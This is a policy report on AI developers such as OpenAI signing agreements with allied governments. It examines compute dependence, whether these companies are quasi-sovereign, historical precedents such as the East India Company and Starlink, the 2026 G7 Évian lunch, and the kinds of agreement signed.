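# AI developers as quasi-sovereign powers: their agreements with allied governments, the dependence these create, and competition

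## Why do governments sign agreements with AI developers?

A few companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2025 some of them, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have signed agreements with governments friendly to the United States on data centres, public services, education and security. In this report, the developer is the company that trains the models, the partner government is the foreign government that signs with it, and the home government is the one whose law binds the developer, which is nearly always the US government.

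Partner governments sign mainly because they want to use models they cannot build. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026), while the United States and China control most of the infrastructure behind it. Developers sign partly to earn money from customers, but they also have other reasons.

### Models, training and weights

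A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on a wide range of data such as text, images and computer code, that people adapt to many tasks. The same model can translate a letter, summarise a tax file or write software. The most capable foundation models at a given time are called frontier models.

During training, the model predicts parts of the data, such as the next word in a passage. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real word and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the next prediction more accurate. Repeating this across trillions of words takes many thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The final numbers are the model weights.

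Inference means running the finished model. Chips use the model's weights to turn a question into an answer or an action. A single request costs almost nothing compared with a training run, but the cost recurs with every use. A tax office that relies on a model therefore needs a steady supply of computing power, or compute, for as long as it uses the model.

A model's weights are stored as a very large file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's help. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep it, and customers of these closed models send requests over the internet to a data centre run by the developer or a licensed host. The developer of a closed model can change it, reprice it or stop serving it. A ministry with a copy of an open-weight model can keep running that copy, though no one is obliged to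 supply a better one later. Running a closed model in a data centre on national soil can keep the ministry's data in the country, but the developer still controls the weights.

### Who supplies the AI stack

An AI service needs energy, chips, data centres, cloud software, models and applications. Together, these layers are usually called the AI stack. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the stack more finely, into 14 layers and 137 separate elements, but these six are enough to show where a typical partner government stands.

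Energy is the layer a government can most often supply from home, through power plants and a grid that it owns or regulates, while chips are the layer it can least often supply. Hardware from the American company Nvidia makes up over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field; Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, whoever designed it. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Many buyers also face US export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods or technology go to foreign persons.

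Data centres house the chips used for AI. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI, though this count includes ordinary data centres as well as those for AI. Only 32 countries host data centres specifically for AI, according to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a London-based policy organisation.

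A country can also host a building without controlling what happens in it. Liu and Turobov count the positions that a country's companies hold in the supply chain separately from the activities on its territory. Swiss-headquartered companies hold nine recorded positions, but production and operations in Switzerland account for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while four are in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. They point out that neither kind of connection gives the government control by itself.

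American companies also dominate cloud computing, which lets customers rent computing power in somebody else's data centre. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Meta uses its chips largely for itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A government that signs with a developer may therefore also rely on a second company, usually another American one.

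Most of the models come from the United States and China. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. In *The AI Balance of Power*, he names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest engines of AI innovation. Applications, the top layer of the stack, are more open to other countries. A local software company can build a service for hospitals or courts on a foreign model, and Song and colleagues recommend that many countries concentrate their efforts there.

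### How the world's compute divides

Of all the AI compute that buyers have acquired since 2022, 72 per cent has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (updated 27 October 2026). That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries combined.

The American share of AI compute is rising. It reached 78 per cent of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China's share is larger when measured by number of chips, at about 18 per cent of the total, which the report attributes to export controls and reliance on weaker chip models that reduce the compute each chip provides.

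An older split, still widely quoted, gives the United States about three-quarters of the total, China 15 per cent and everybody else roughly a tenth. It comes from Epoch AI's May 2025 figures for large computing clusters, a dataset that covered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The October 2026 figures rest mainly on customs records, which capture far more of the trade because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The two splits therefore measure different things, and the change in China's figure from 15 to 10 per cent does not show that it lost a third of its share. Smuggling makes China's share more uncertain still. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

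The 18 per cent probably overstates partner governments' control over computing power. The figure is based on where chips are, so a cluster in Europe or the Gulf counts towards "everyone else" even if an American company owns it and decides who may use it.

### Why most governments cannot train a frontier model

Money is the first obstacle officials mention to training a state's own model, and most treasuries cannot afford the amounts involved. America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. But a rich state could fund one training run and still fail, because it would also need chips that other buyers have already ordered, a site with enough electricity, and researchers whom the leading companies also want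 to hire. It would then need all of this again for the next model. A developer can spread the expense over customers around the world, while a state that trains a model for its own administration has far fewer users to spread it over.

The leading AI developers keep adding computing power while newcomers build their own. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy find that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to hold less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major AI cluster in operation. France and Australia plan gigawatt-scale sites (a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor), but these will at best match what the industry's leaders built years earlier. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute was growing faster than the world's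 total.

Song and colleagues argue that replicating frontier models is neither feasible nor necessary for most states, which will gain more by using existing models widely. Segal reports that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states have a similar hope, but is less sure of it. If AI systems start to improve AI systems, the followers may never catch up, however well they use the models they buy. On either view, a government needs access to somebody else's model in the short run, so it has a reason to negotiate with a developer.

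### What governments want

The most obvious reason is to improve public services. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under an agreement Chile signed in November 2026, its science ministry and OpenAI will explore using AI in the ministry's paperwork and train civil servants to use it safely. Abu Dhabi has gone further by starting a pilot on food imports, in which AI helps with the regulatory checks and officials keep the final decision (Free Press Journal, *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*, 2026).

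Governments also sign these agreements because they want economic growth and fear falling behind. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, makes this case by describing a "capability overhang", a gap between people who use AI to the full and everybody else. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) reports that the typical power user uses about seven times as much of the models' advanced reasoning as the typical user. Among more than 70 countries with heavy ChatGPT use, some use three times as much of it per person as others, and Vietnam and Pakistan rank near the top for use of tools that carry out tasks on their own. These figures come from a company that sells AI, and they measure how people use ChatGPT, not economic output. Still, they give finance ministers a reason to think that income alone does not determine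 whether a country falls behind.

In January 2026, OpenAI added cybersecurity and disaster preparedness to what it offers governments. A model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, so a government has good reason to seek early access for its own defenders. Another motive is to get priority over other countries. Song and colleagues expect providers to favour countries that show strong, coordinated demand, and a minister who believes this may sign early even if the agreement isn't binding.

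Local data centres can bring jobs and construction, and they keep sensitive data subject to national law. They may also keep hospitals and ministries running if a foreign connection fails. Song and colleagues accept that critical services need some domestic compute, but think governments overstate how much they need.

When a government chooses an AI supplier, it is partly choosing between the United States and China. China offers affordable, ready-made AI infrastructure. The United Arab Emirates chose American compute and in return accepted US export controls and limits on its work with China, while Singapore deals with both countries.

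### What developers want

Partner governments bring AI developers customers, sometimes millions of them. In May 2026 Malta agreed to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. The first participants in OpenAI's education programme were Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and a body representing Italy's universities. Students who learn with one company's tools may well ask for them later at work, but the programme is too new to tell.

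Developers also need sites and electricity for their data centres. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy modelled the finances of data centres in different countries and found that speed matters more than cheap power or tax breaks. In their example, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American facility more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 per cent of its total value. A company should accept at least double the American price of electricity if that lets it open a year sooner. This is because the chips, which cost about the same everywhere, make up most of the expense and earn nothing until the data centre is connected to the grid.

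A partner government with no chip industry or large fund can still offer speed, by granting permits quickly and moving projects up the queue for grid connections. The United States and the Emirates lead the Carnegie ranking and Germany comes last, largely because of speed. But a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Osborne has courted Canada for data centres.

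Some partners provide capital. When OpenAI (2025) launched its programme for governments, it said that partner countries would also invest in Stargate, its joint venture for building data centres. Few governments can invest enough to matter to a developer, but the Gulf states can. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, was among Stargate's founding backers, and *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region were discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

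The political support a developer gains from these agreements is harder to value. OpenAI presents its foreign agreements as a way to spread "democratic AI" and extend American leadership, in coordination with the US government. In an October 2025 submission, it also asked that government to help pay for workforce training and to adopt frontier AI in federal agencies. A developer that gets allies to use American technology has a stronger case for such requests, and a foreign government that relies on its models has a reason to want it to succeed.

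### Timeline, January 2025 to November 2026

- 21 January 2025: President Trump announces Stargate, which plans to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029.
- 7 May 2025: OpenAI launches OpenAI for Countries, with a first goal of ten national or regional projects.
- 22 May 2025: OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and four other firms announce Stargate UAE, a data centre project in the Emirates.
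- 10 October 2025: OpenAI and Sur Energy sign a letter of intent for a data centre in Argentina, which had gone no further by May 2026.
- 21 January 2026: OpenAI adds education, health, cybersecurity and other fields to its offer.
- May 2026: Malta agrees to provide free ChatGPT Plus to its citizens.
- June 2026: A US government order takes two leading models offline worldwide.
- Early November 2026: Abu Dhabi signs four agreements with OpenAI, on government services, energy, investment and education.
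- 17 November 2026: Chile signs a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI, with support from a US Commerce Department export programme.

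## What would make a company quasi-sovereign?

An AI developer is quasi-sovereign if it holds some of the powers or recognition normally reserved to states, without being one. Signing agreements with foreign governments is not enough, because many other companies do the same. Oil companies negotiate drilling rights, for example, and arms makers sell jets with decades of maintenance included.

### Authority and control

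Sovereignty usually means supreme authority within a territory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty*. Authority includes a right to command, so a robber who makes a shopkeeper open the till has power but not authority. Today a sovereign's right to command almost always rests on a body of law. Police chiefs and corporate executives also command people, but their authority is not supreme because they answer to somebody above them. People come under a state's authority by living within its territory, whatever their religion or family.

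In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Washington think tank the Hudson Institute, Fried finds the same distinction in Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI. The pope rejects "the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern".

Sovereignty also depends on other states recognising a government and accepting that they should stay out of its affairs. This legal recognition normally accompanies effective control, but either can exist without the other. A government in exile may keep its embassies after an invader has taken the country, while a rebel army may run a province for years without foreign recognition. A technology company with state-like powers would usually resemble the rebels, because it would control something important but have little or no legal standing as a sovereign.

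The German sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its "monopoly over the legitimate use of force", as quoted in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025). Criminals use force too, but only the state can make it lawful. Singh and Reuel also cite a later view from the political scientist Robert Rotberg, who measures a state's capacity by how well it delivers the most important public goods, from security to health care and education. No technology company comes near to being a state by Weber's standard, but a company that ran a country's schools and clinics would be doing much of a state's work by Rotberg's, even if it had no armed force.

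The jurist Carl Schmitt thought that emergencies show who is sovereign. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) summarises his view that the sovereign is whoever can declare an exception and suspend the normal rules. If Schmitt was right, years of smooth business between a company and a government are little evidence of which of them is in charge.

A quasi-sovereign company holds some of the powers that sovereigns exercise, though no court or foreign ministry grants it that status. Some theorists would object to the prefix "quasi". Ford (1998) notes in *Sovereignty* that sovereign authority was traditionally absolute, perpetual and indivisible, and the scholar Alan James holds that a state either has it or doesn't. On that view, a partly sovereign company is a contradiction. But the powers of a sovereign are easier to divide than the title. Members of the European Union run their own defence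 while sharing control of trade policy, and in medieval Europe many lords and bishops held lawful authority that was rarely supreme.

### A checklist of six powers

| Power | What would count | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Making binding rules | The company writes and enforces rules that people or governments cannot realistically escape by leaving | Terms of service that a customer can reject by choosing another supplier |
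| Providing public goods | The company itself runs a service that people expect from the state, such as security or schooling | Selling software to the ministry that runs the service |
| Using or withholding force | The company commands armed people, or decides whether a state's forces can carry out an operation | Selling weapons that the buyer uses as it likes |
| Raising revenue | People must pay whether or not they want what the company offers | Prices, however high, for something people choose to buy |
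| Being received as a diplomatic equal | States negotiate with the company and accept its commitments as they would another state's | An invitation, a photograph or a friendly meeting |
| Refusing a state | The company turns down a government's demand, by its own decision, and the refusal holds | Declining a contract that a rival will take, or obeying another government's order |

"Public goods" has Rotberg's broad meaning here. Economists usually reserve the term for things such as street lighting, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which are hard to deny to anyone. An AI service behind a password is not a public good in that sense, because its provider can deny people access.

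A company may have one of these powers over some governments and not others. It might be able to refuse a small partner government that has no other supplier, yet have to obey its home government, whose courts can fine it and whose police can enter its offices. Each row therefore needs separate answers for the home government and for foreign ones. Adding up the rows would also mislead, because some powers, such as having an army, matter more than symbolic ones, such as being photographed with a president.

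Being large and rich does not by itself give a company any of the six powers, although commentators often treat size as evidence of quasi-sovereignty. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, argues that private companies now compete for global power, and as part of that case places Nvidia's market value just below Germany's annual GDP and just above Japan's. But market value is the price investors put on all of a company's future profits, while GDP is what a country produces in one year. Nvidia can use its wealth to hire lobbyists and outbid governments for engineers, but it cannot tax anyone.

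### Companies as rulers of digital space

The best-known version of the claim comes from Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group. His 2021 article "The Technopolar Moment" adapts the terms "unipolar" and "bipolar", which describe a world with one or two dominant states, to a world in which companies are also centres of power. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer summarises the argument that a handful of very large technology companies have gained enough power to take control over societies, economies and even national security away from states. In the sentence that Segal quotes, these companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, which regulators cannot reach.

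Content moderation is the clearest example. A state has a stronger legal claim than a social network to decide which posts are removed, but the company controls the platform. It can remove a post in every country within seconds, while a court may need months and its order usually applies only in its own country.

Bremmer did not say that companies had become states. The same 2021 article accepts that they "face constraints on their power to act", according to The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, which answers its own question with "Not really". In 2025 he extended the claim from digital space to "the physical world", in a passage reproduced by The Living Library. His reason, given in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, is that governments now rely on private companies for cloud systems, data centres and satellites.

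By then Bremmer had also changed his view of the contest between governments and technology companies. Governments had reasserted themselves through export bans and industrial policy, and American technology leaders had moved closer to Washington. He now describes a United States in which a few companies shape public policy, sometimes with the government's backing, and a China in which companies serve the Communist Party. This differs from his 2021 claim, because a company that gains power by influencing its own government has not taken that power from the state, though it may have taken it from voters.

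Vili Lehdonvirta's book *Cloud Empires* (2022) describes life under a platform's rules. According to Singh and Reuel's summary of the book, the internet was supposed to free people from repressive institutions, but the technology giants came to rule it like autocrats, with users and workers as their "hapless subjects". An online marketplace decides who may sell, settles disputes between buyers and sellers, and takes a share of each sale. A seller who dislikes the rules can leave, but loses access to the marketplace's buyers. When leaving means losing the business, the terms of service work much like law and the marketplace's commission begins to resemble a tax.

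Weymouth (2025), in *Digital Disintegration*, applies a similar idea to AI, calling the leading firms "digital warlords" because they decide who may use advanced AI and on what conditions. OpenAI enforces its usage and licensing terms on customers worldwide. Nvidia controls CUDA, the programming software that has become the standard way to develop AI on its chips, so other companies have to work with a standard they did not help set.

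Weymouth accepts that, unlike warlords, these firms do not govern populations by force. Warlords also do well where the state is weak, while most of the leading AI companies are based in the world's most powerful state. Weymouth argues that the companies are still independent centres of power, which governments try to contain or win over. States offer them cheap energy, market access and lighter rules in return for technology. Segal suggests that a company could cut off a weaker state's access to models or compute in a dispute over tax or content moderation.

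### Whether economic power can replace political power

Susana Coroado, who studied the European Union's plans to regulate large technology companies, does not expect these companies to replace states. According to Singh and Reuel, Coroado's 2023 paper *Leviathan vs Goliath* argues that those who hold economic power don't necessarily aim to replace political power and aren't necessarily able to.

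A technology company makes money because courts enforce its contracts, police protect its buildings and a central bank keeps its customers' currency stable. If it displaced the state, it would have to provide all this itself. It would also become responsible for pensions, prisons and flood defences, which would bring its shareholders little benefit.

Some technology leaders have nevertheless had such ambitions. GZERO Media's *The next great game* describes Bremmer's classification of companies, in which "techno-utopians" expect history and innovation to help them replace governments in important ways. But by 2025 Bremmer thought that several prominent techno-utopians had given up on escaping the state and were trying to capture it instead, partly because the newest technologies cannot grow without state support. This change is evidence for Coroado's view of what companies are able to do.

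This is also close to Coroado's worry that very rich companies may capture political institutions, or ignore both those institutions and the laws meant to regulate companies. The two writers therefore disagree less than their vocabulary suggests, since neither expects a company to take over all the functions of government. They still disagree about how much it matters if a company can overrule a government on one important question but leaves everything else to the government. The word "quasi-sovereign" is useful for describing that situation.

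### How states and companies strengthen each other

Singh and Reuel criticise much of this literature for treating the relationship as a fight, in which companies gain power only when states lose it. They define power as the ability to influence, constrain or enable what the other side does. They then sort interactions by who acts and whether the other side ends up stronger or weaker, which produces four combinations, each with a case:

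- **A state strengthens companies.** The second Trump administration repealed its predecessor's main executive order on AI safety and promoted the Stargate data centre plan.
- **A state weakens companies.** The European Union requires outside audits of the largest online platforms and can fine them up to 6 per cent of their annual turnover.
- **A company strengthens a state.** Chinese government services use models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and the models avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.
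- **A company weakens a state.** Russia used Facebook, which belongs to Meta, to interfere in the 2016 US election, and Russians later used Meta's platforms to get around their own government's control of the media.

Governments and companies can both use political, economic or technical means. A government can restrain a company by passing a law, imposing a tariff or limiting its access to the electricity grid. A company can resist by lobbying, threatening to move abroad or keeping the workings of its model secret.

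The Meta case is the weakest of the four. In 2016 one state attacked another, and Meta supplied the means. Singh and Reuel concede they cannot tell whether companies such as Meta undermine states deliberately or are neutral intermediaries. Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022, which suggests a determined government can still shut a platform out, though with some downsides. Singh and Reuel also have no measure of how much power shifts, and they concentrate on the largest powers.

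The scheme pairs one company with one state, but a developer that sells to a partner government also has a home government, so the scheme needs to include that government as a third participant. The same agreement might improve the partner's public services and give Washington more influence over the partner. The effect can also reverse over time. Singh and Reuel note that a company that helps a state with surveillance may strengthen that state at first and later leave it dependent on the technology.

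### Champions, utilities, contractors and instruments

Many powerful companies fit the older description of a national champion, a company that its government favours, for instance with contracts or protection from competition law. Bremmer puts Microsoft in this group, along with Palantir, which supplies data software to armies and government agencies. A champion may be very influential, but it owes its privileges to a government that can withdraw them.

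Dependence gives a supplier state-like power only if the supplier is free to set the terms or refuse service. Bremmer thinks the big technology companies have become utilities "with geopolitical consequences", but utilities often lack that freedom. A regulator commonly controls what a water company charges and stops it from turning away households that pay, so a town may depend on the company completely without being its subject.

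A defence contractor supplies the means of force and lets the customer decide whether to use them, but some AI developers want to keep a say in that decision. Fried discusses the 2026 dispute in which Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of its Claude models, and argues that an army may see a supplier with a right to suspend service as a weakness in its own operations. Fried asks whether a private corporation should have "a de facto veto over state action". A contractor with such a veto would belong in the last row of the checklist.

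A company is an instrument of its home government when it carries out that government's policy abroad, willingly or under orders. A partner government may find this the hardest case to recognise, because a service shutdown looks the same whoever decided on it. Anthropic took two models offline worldwide in June 2026 on the US government's orders, so the episode is more evidence of American state power than of Anthropic's. One company can also have several of these roles, as a champion to its home government and a utility to a foreign ministry.

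### The British East India Company

The British East India Company is the usual historical precedent. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal charter to trade with Asia. Singh and Reuel note that by the 19th century it had a private army and a structure of government, and collected taxes.

The East India Company met nearly every criterion on the checklist. Its rules bound millions of Indians who had never signed a contract with it and could not opt out. It fought wars against Indian rulers and made treaties with them. Its right to tax had a recognised legal source, because the Mughal emperor, under military pressure, granted it the revenues of Bengal in 1765. It was weakest on public goods, which shows that a company can acquire a state's powers without accepting a state's duties. The Company ran courts and police, but it kept collecting revenue through the Bengal famine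 of 1770.

Even so, the Company was not sovereign. Ford records the traditional requirement that a sovereign's authority be perpetual and not delegated for a time. The Company could depose an Indian prince, but its own authority was temporary and came from Parliament, which it could not refuse. Parliament renewed the charter for twenty years at a time in 1793, 1813 and 1833, and in 1858, after a great rebellion in India, it transferred the Company's territories to the Crown.

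Unlike the Company, a modern technology company has no army and collects no taxes, and anyone who uses this precedent has to account for those differences. The more useful parallel is that the Company was both a subject at home and a ruler abroad.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, a satellite internet network owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, shows how a company with no soldiers can affect a war. According to Bremmer, SpaceX shipped terminals to Ukraine within days of Russia's 2022 invasion and kept the country online. Months later, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea so that its naval drones could attack Russian ships. Musk refused because he feared escalation, and the Pentagon could not change his mind.

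On this account, the company provided an important public good, then refused a government at war something its forces needed for an attack. A missile maker rarely has this choice, because the buyer decides when to fire the missiles once they have arrived. A satellite operator or the developer of a closed AI model provides a continuous service, so it can reconsider at any time.

The other rows show weaker evidence of quasi-sovereignty. SpaceX has a kind of rule-making power because it decides where its network works, but it charges fees rather than taxes. Ukraine had to ask a businessman for help that it might otherwise have sought from an ally, but asking him did not amount to recognising him as an equal.

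Bremmer uses the episode to illustrate his thesis, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Refusing to extend coverage is a smaller step than cutting off a service already in use. More importantly, he describes the Pentagon trying to persuade Musk, not Musk defying a legal order. SpaceX needs American licences to launch rockets and use radio frequencies. The episode is good evidence that the company could refuse Ukraine, but weak evidence about what it could refuse the United States. Newman also cites reports of Starlink in other conflict zones, from the Sahel to Iran.

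### The G7 lunch at Évian

In June 2026 the leaders of the G7 countries met at Évian-les-Bains in France, and on the last day they had lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat on either side of President Trump, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). President Macron, the host, sat between Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Marc Benioff of the business software company Salesforce.

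Altman held separate meetings with many of the heads of state. He, Amodei and Alexandr Wang of Meta each posed with Macron in front of a French flag, in the chair where a visiting president or prime minister normally sits. Axios concluded that the companies were "now the equivalent of nation-states". The Policy Center for the New South's *Évian 2026* (2026) describes them a little more cautiously as "quasi-diplomatic players", almost on a level with national leaders.

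The 2026 summit was only the second at which G7 leaders met business representatives in a formal session, according to Kirton (2026) in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*. Behram (2026), in *The Company They Keep*, adds that the heads of the three leading AI developers had never before attended the same G7 summit, and that the G7 had until recently treated such people as subjects of regulation. But the first such session, with internet executives at Deauville in 2011, was not followed by another for fifteen years, so an invitation of this kind need not lead to a permanent place.

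The guest list is also evidence against reading the seating as a ranking of powers. Salesforce is not a leading developer of frontier models, yet its chief executive sat next to the host. The Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) names smaller AI companies from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain among those invited. That is one for every G7 member except the United States, which suggests that nationality as well as influence affected who was invited. The G7 Research Group's *List of business leaders participating in the working lunch* (2026) groups the countries as members, partners or invited guests, and puts the executives on a separate list for this one meal.

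The executives did not ask for the standing of states either. Altman told the leaders that OpenAI was an American company subject to American law, and urged them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Amodei and Hassabis called for a coalition under US leadership to shape international AI rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, and the lunch produced no binding commitments. Executives may have commercial reasons to sound modest in front of people who can regulate them, so their words are weaker evidence than the lack of any formal role.

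By the checklist's criteria, the lunch gave the companies some of the courtesies of diplomacy without its legal substance. It also showed why leaders thought the courtesies worthwhile, as Altman heard repeatedly that governments wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters afterwards that common safety standards, in a process led by the United States, could help countries keep their access to frontier models.

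## What do the agreements commit each side to?

The documents that governments have signed with AI developers contain few promises a court could enforce, although government leaders at Évian wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. Most are memoranda of understanding, which are statements of intent and usually not legally binding. The binding terms are mostly in separate contracts for subscriptions, buildings or computing power, which a local company often signs instead of the state.

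### OpenAI for Countries

When OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, it offered governments help building data centres, a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, and continued improvements to the security of its models. It would also set up a national start-up fund, using local money and its own. Partner countries would invest in Stargate.

Most partners have taken only part of this package. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford HAI policy brief (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026), found public information on 18 initiatives under way in June 2026. About half involved Stargate, six covered only education, and the Australian one included a computing investment outside Stargate. The count includes any initiative that explicitly belonged to OpenAI for Countries, its European version or its education programme, so a data centre costing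 billions and software licences for schools each count as one initiative.

Chile joined in November 2026, which brings the total to at least 19 countries if none of the others has lapsed. The four agreements Abu Dhabi signed that month extend an existing partnership, so they do not add to the count. Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, gave a lower figure of ten other countries, including South Korea, Britain, Italy, Ireland, Australia and Germany, according to an El Mercurio report carried in Grupo de Diarios América's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026). She may have left out the programmes that cover only education. Neither figure measures how much work is under way. Britain, for example, still has its memorandum, although OpenAI has shelved the data centre it planned there.

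### Six types of agreement

A country may have several types of agreement at once. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, though individual contracts vary and governments and companies publish few of them.

| Type | Who pays | Who owns the hardware | What is binding | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually nobody at first | No hardware changes hands | Usually nothing | Either side stops taking part |
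| National chatbot licence | The government, the developer or both; citizens pay nothing | The developer or its cloud host | The subscription terms | The free period runs out |
| Education programme | A ministry, university or donor, sometimes with free credits from the developer | The developer or its cloud host | The licence for the school version | The licence runs out |
| Data-centre project | Mostly local companies and investors | Usually whoever pays for the site | Building, leasing and supply contracts | A partner withdraws or a contract expires |
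| Data for access | The country supplies data and the developer adapts its model | The developer or its cloud host | Any licence that covers the data | The developer withdraws access, but the model keeps what it learned |
| Safety testing or security cooperation | Each side covers its own costs | Each side keeps its own | Usually little beyond confidentiality | Either side stops sharing information |

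The developer keeps the weights of its closed models in all six types of agreement. Meinhardt and colleagues write that OpenAI sells access to AI, not ownership of it. A partner can adapt OpenAI's models to its language and sometimes to its own data, but cannot inspect or modify the underlying system. OpenAI argues that most countries could not realistically have an independent model, so they should aim for the access that suits them best.

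OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a conference in Malaysia, "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering" (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*). This is a fair description of how the two sides divide the decisions. A health ministry can decide whether to use the model for appointments or for medical records, while OpenAI decides which model the ministry gets and when to retire it.

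On the same panel, Kiril Evtimov, chief technology officer of the Emirati company G42, suggested that governments could use open-source models for some purposes, such as public services, when other options cost too much. "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get," he said. He was speaking for OpenAI's richest partner, so countries with less money can expect less control.

### What a memorandum contains

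Britain has published the whole of its memorandum with OpenAI, which makes it the easiest of these agreements to examine. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers the use of AI in government and business, infrastructure, and the exchange of technical information.

The memorandum's firmest promises are to collaborate and to look for opportunities, and nearly every specific activity is introduced with the word "may". For example, the two sides may work on problems in justice, defence and education technology, and OpenAI may take part in AI Growth Zones, areas where the government speeds up planning and grid connections for data centres. The last paragraph describes the memorandum as voluntary and not legally binding, and leaves the government free in its later purchasing decisions. OpenAI's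 own announcement likewise refers to "non-binding commitments to explore".

The section on technical information is the most useful to the government. It provides for a possible new programme to share information about the models' capabilities and risks, building on OpenAI's existing work with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute needs the developer's cooperation to test them well, because an outsider sees only the finished product. But the promise is voluntary, so OpenAI could stop sharing information if an evaluation became inconvenient.

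Even a non-binding memorandum can involve large sums, and in Singapore the developer is the one paying. MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*, a press release from the digital development ministry, reports that OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million (about US$230 million) to a partnership centred on an applied AI laboratory. OpenAI (2026) describes the aim as supporting Singapore's national AI strategy. Such a commitment can include salaries and free use of models as well as cash, and the Singapore figure is less than 1 per cent of the cost of Stargate UAE.

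South Korea makes memory chips, which OpenAI needs even more. OpenAI's *Samsung and SK join Stargate* describes a memorandum in which the country's science ministry agreed only to evaluate opportunities for building data centres there. On the same day, OpenAI announced partnerships under which Samsung and SK Hynix plan to increase production to 900,000 wafer starts a month (a wafer is the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips). A country whose companies supply a scarce part has a much stronger negotiating position than one that only buys the finished service.

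### Chatbots, schools and language data

Malta's agreement to give its citizens free ChatGPT Plus is the clearest example of a national licence. A subscription costs about $20 a month, so half a million would cost $120 million a year at full price. A state this small would have good reason to ask for a large discount or limit who qualifies. Unless the government renews the agreement when the free period ends, people who rely on the paid version will have to pay for it themselves or go back to the basic one.

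The Emirati agreement of 2025 also covers ChatGPT, but accounts of it differ. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* reports that OpenAI said an enhanced version would be free nationwide. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* is vaguer. It promises to "enable ChatGPT nationwide" and give people the ability to use OpenAI's technology, which could mean a free subscription for everyone or little more than a service that anyone in the country can buy.

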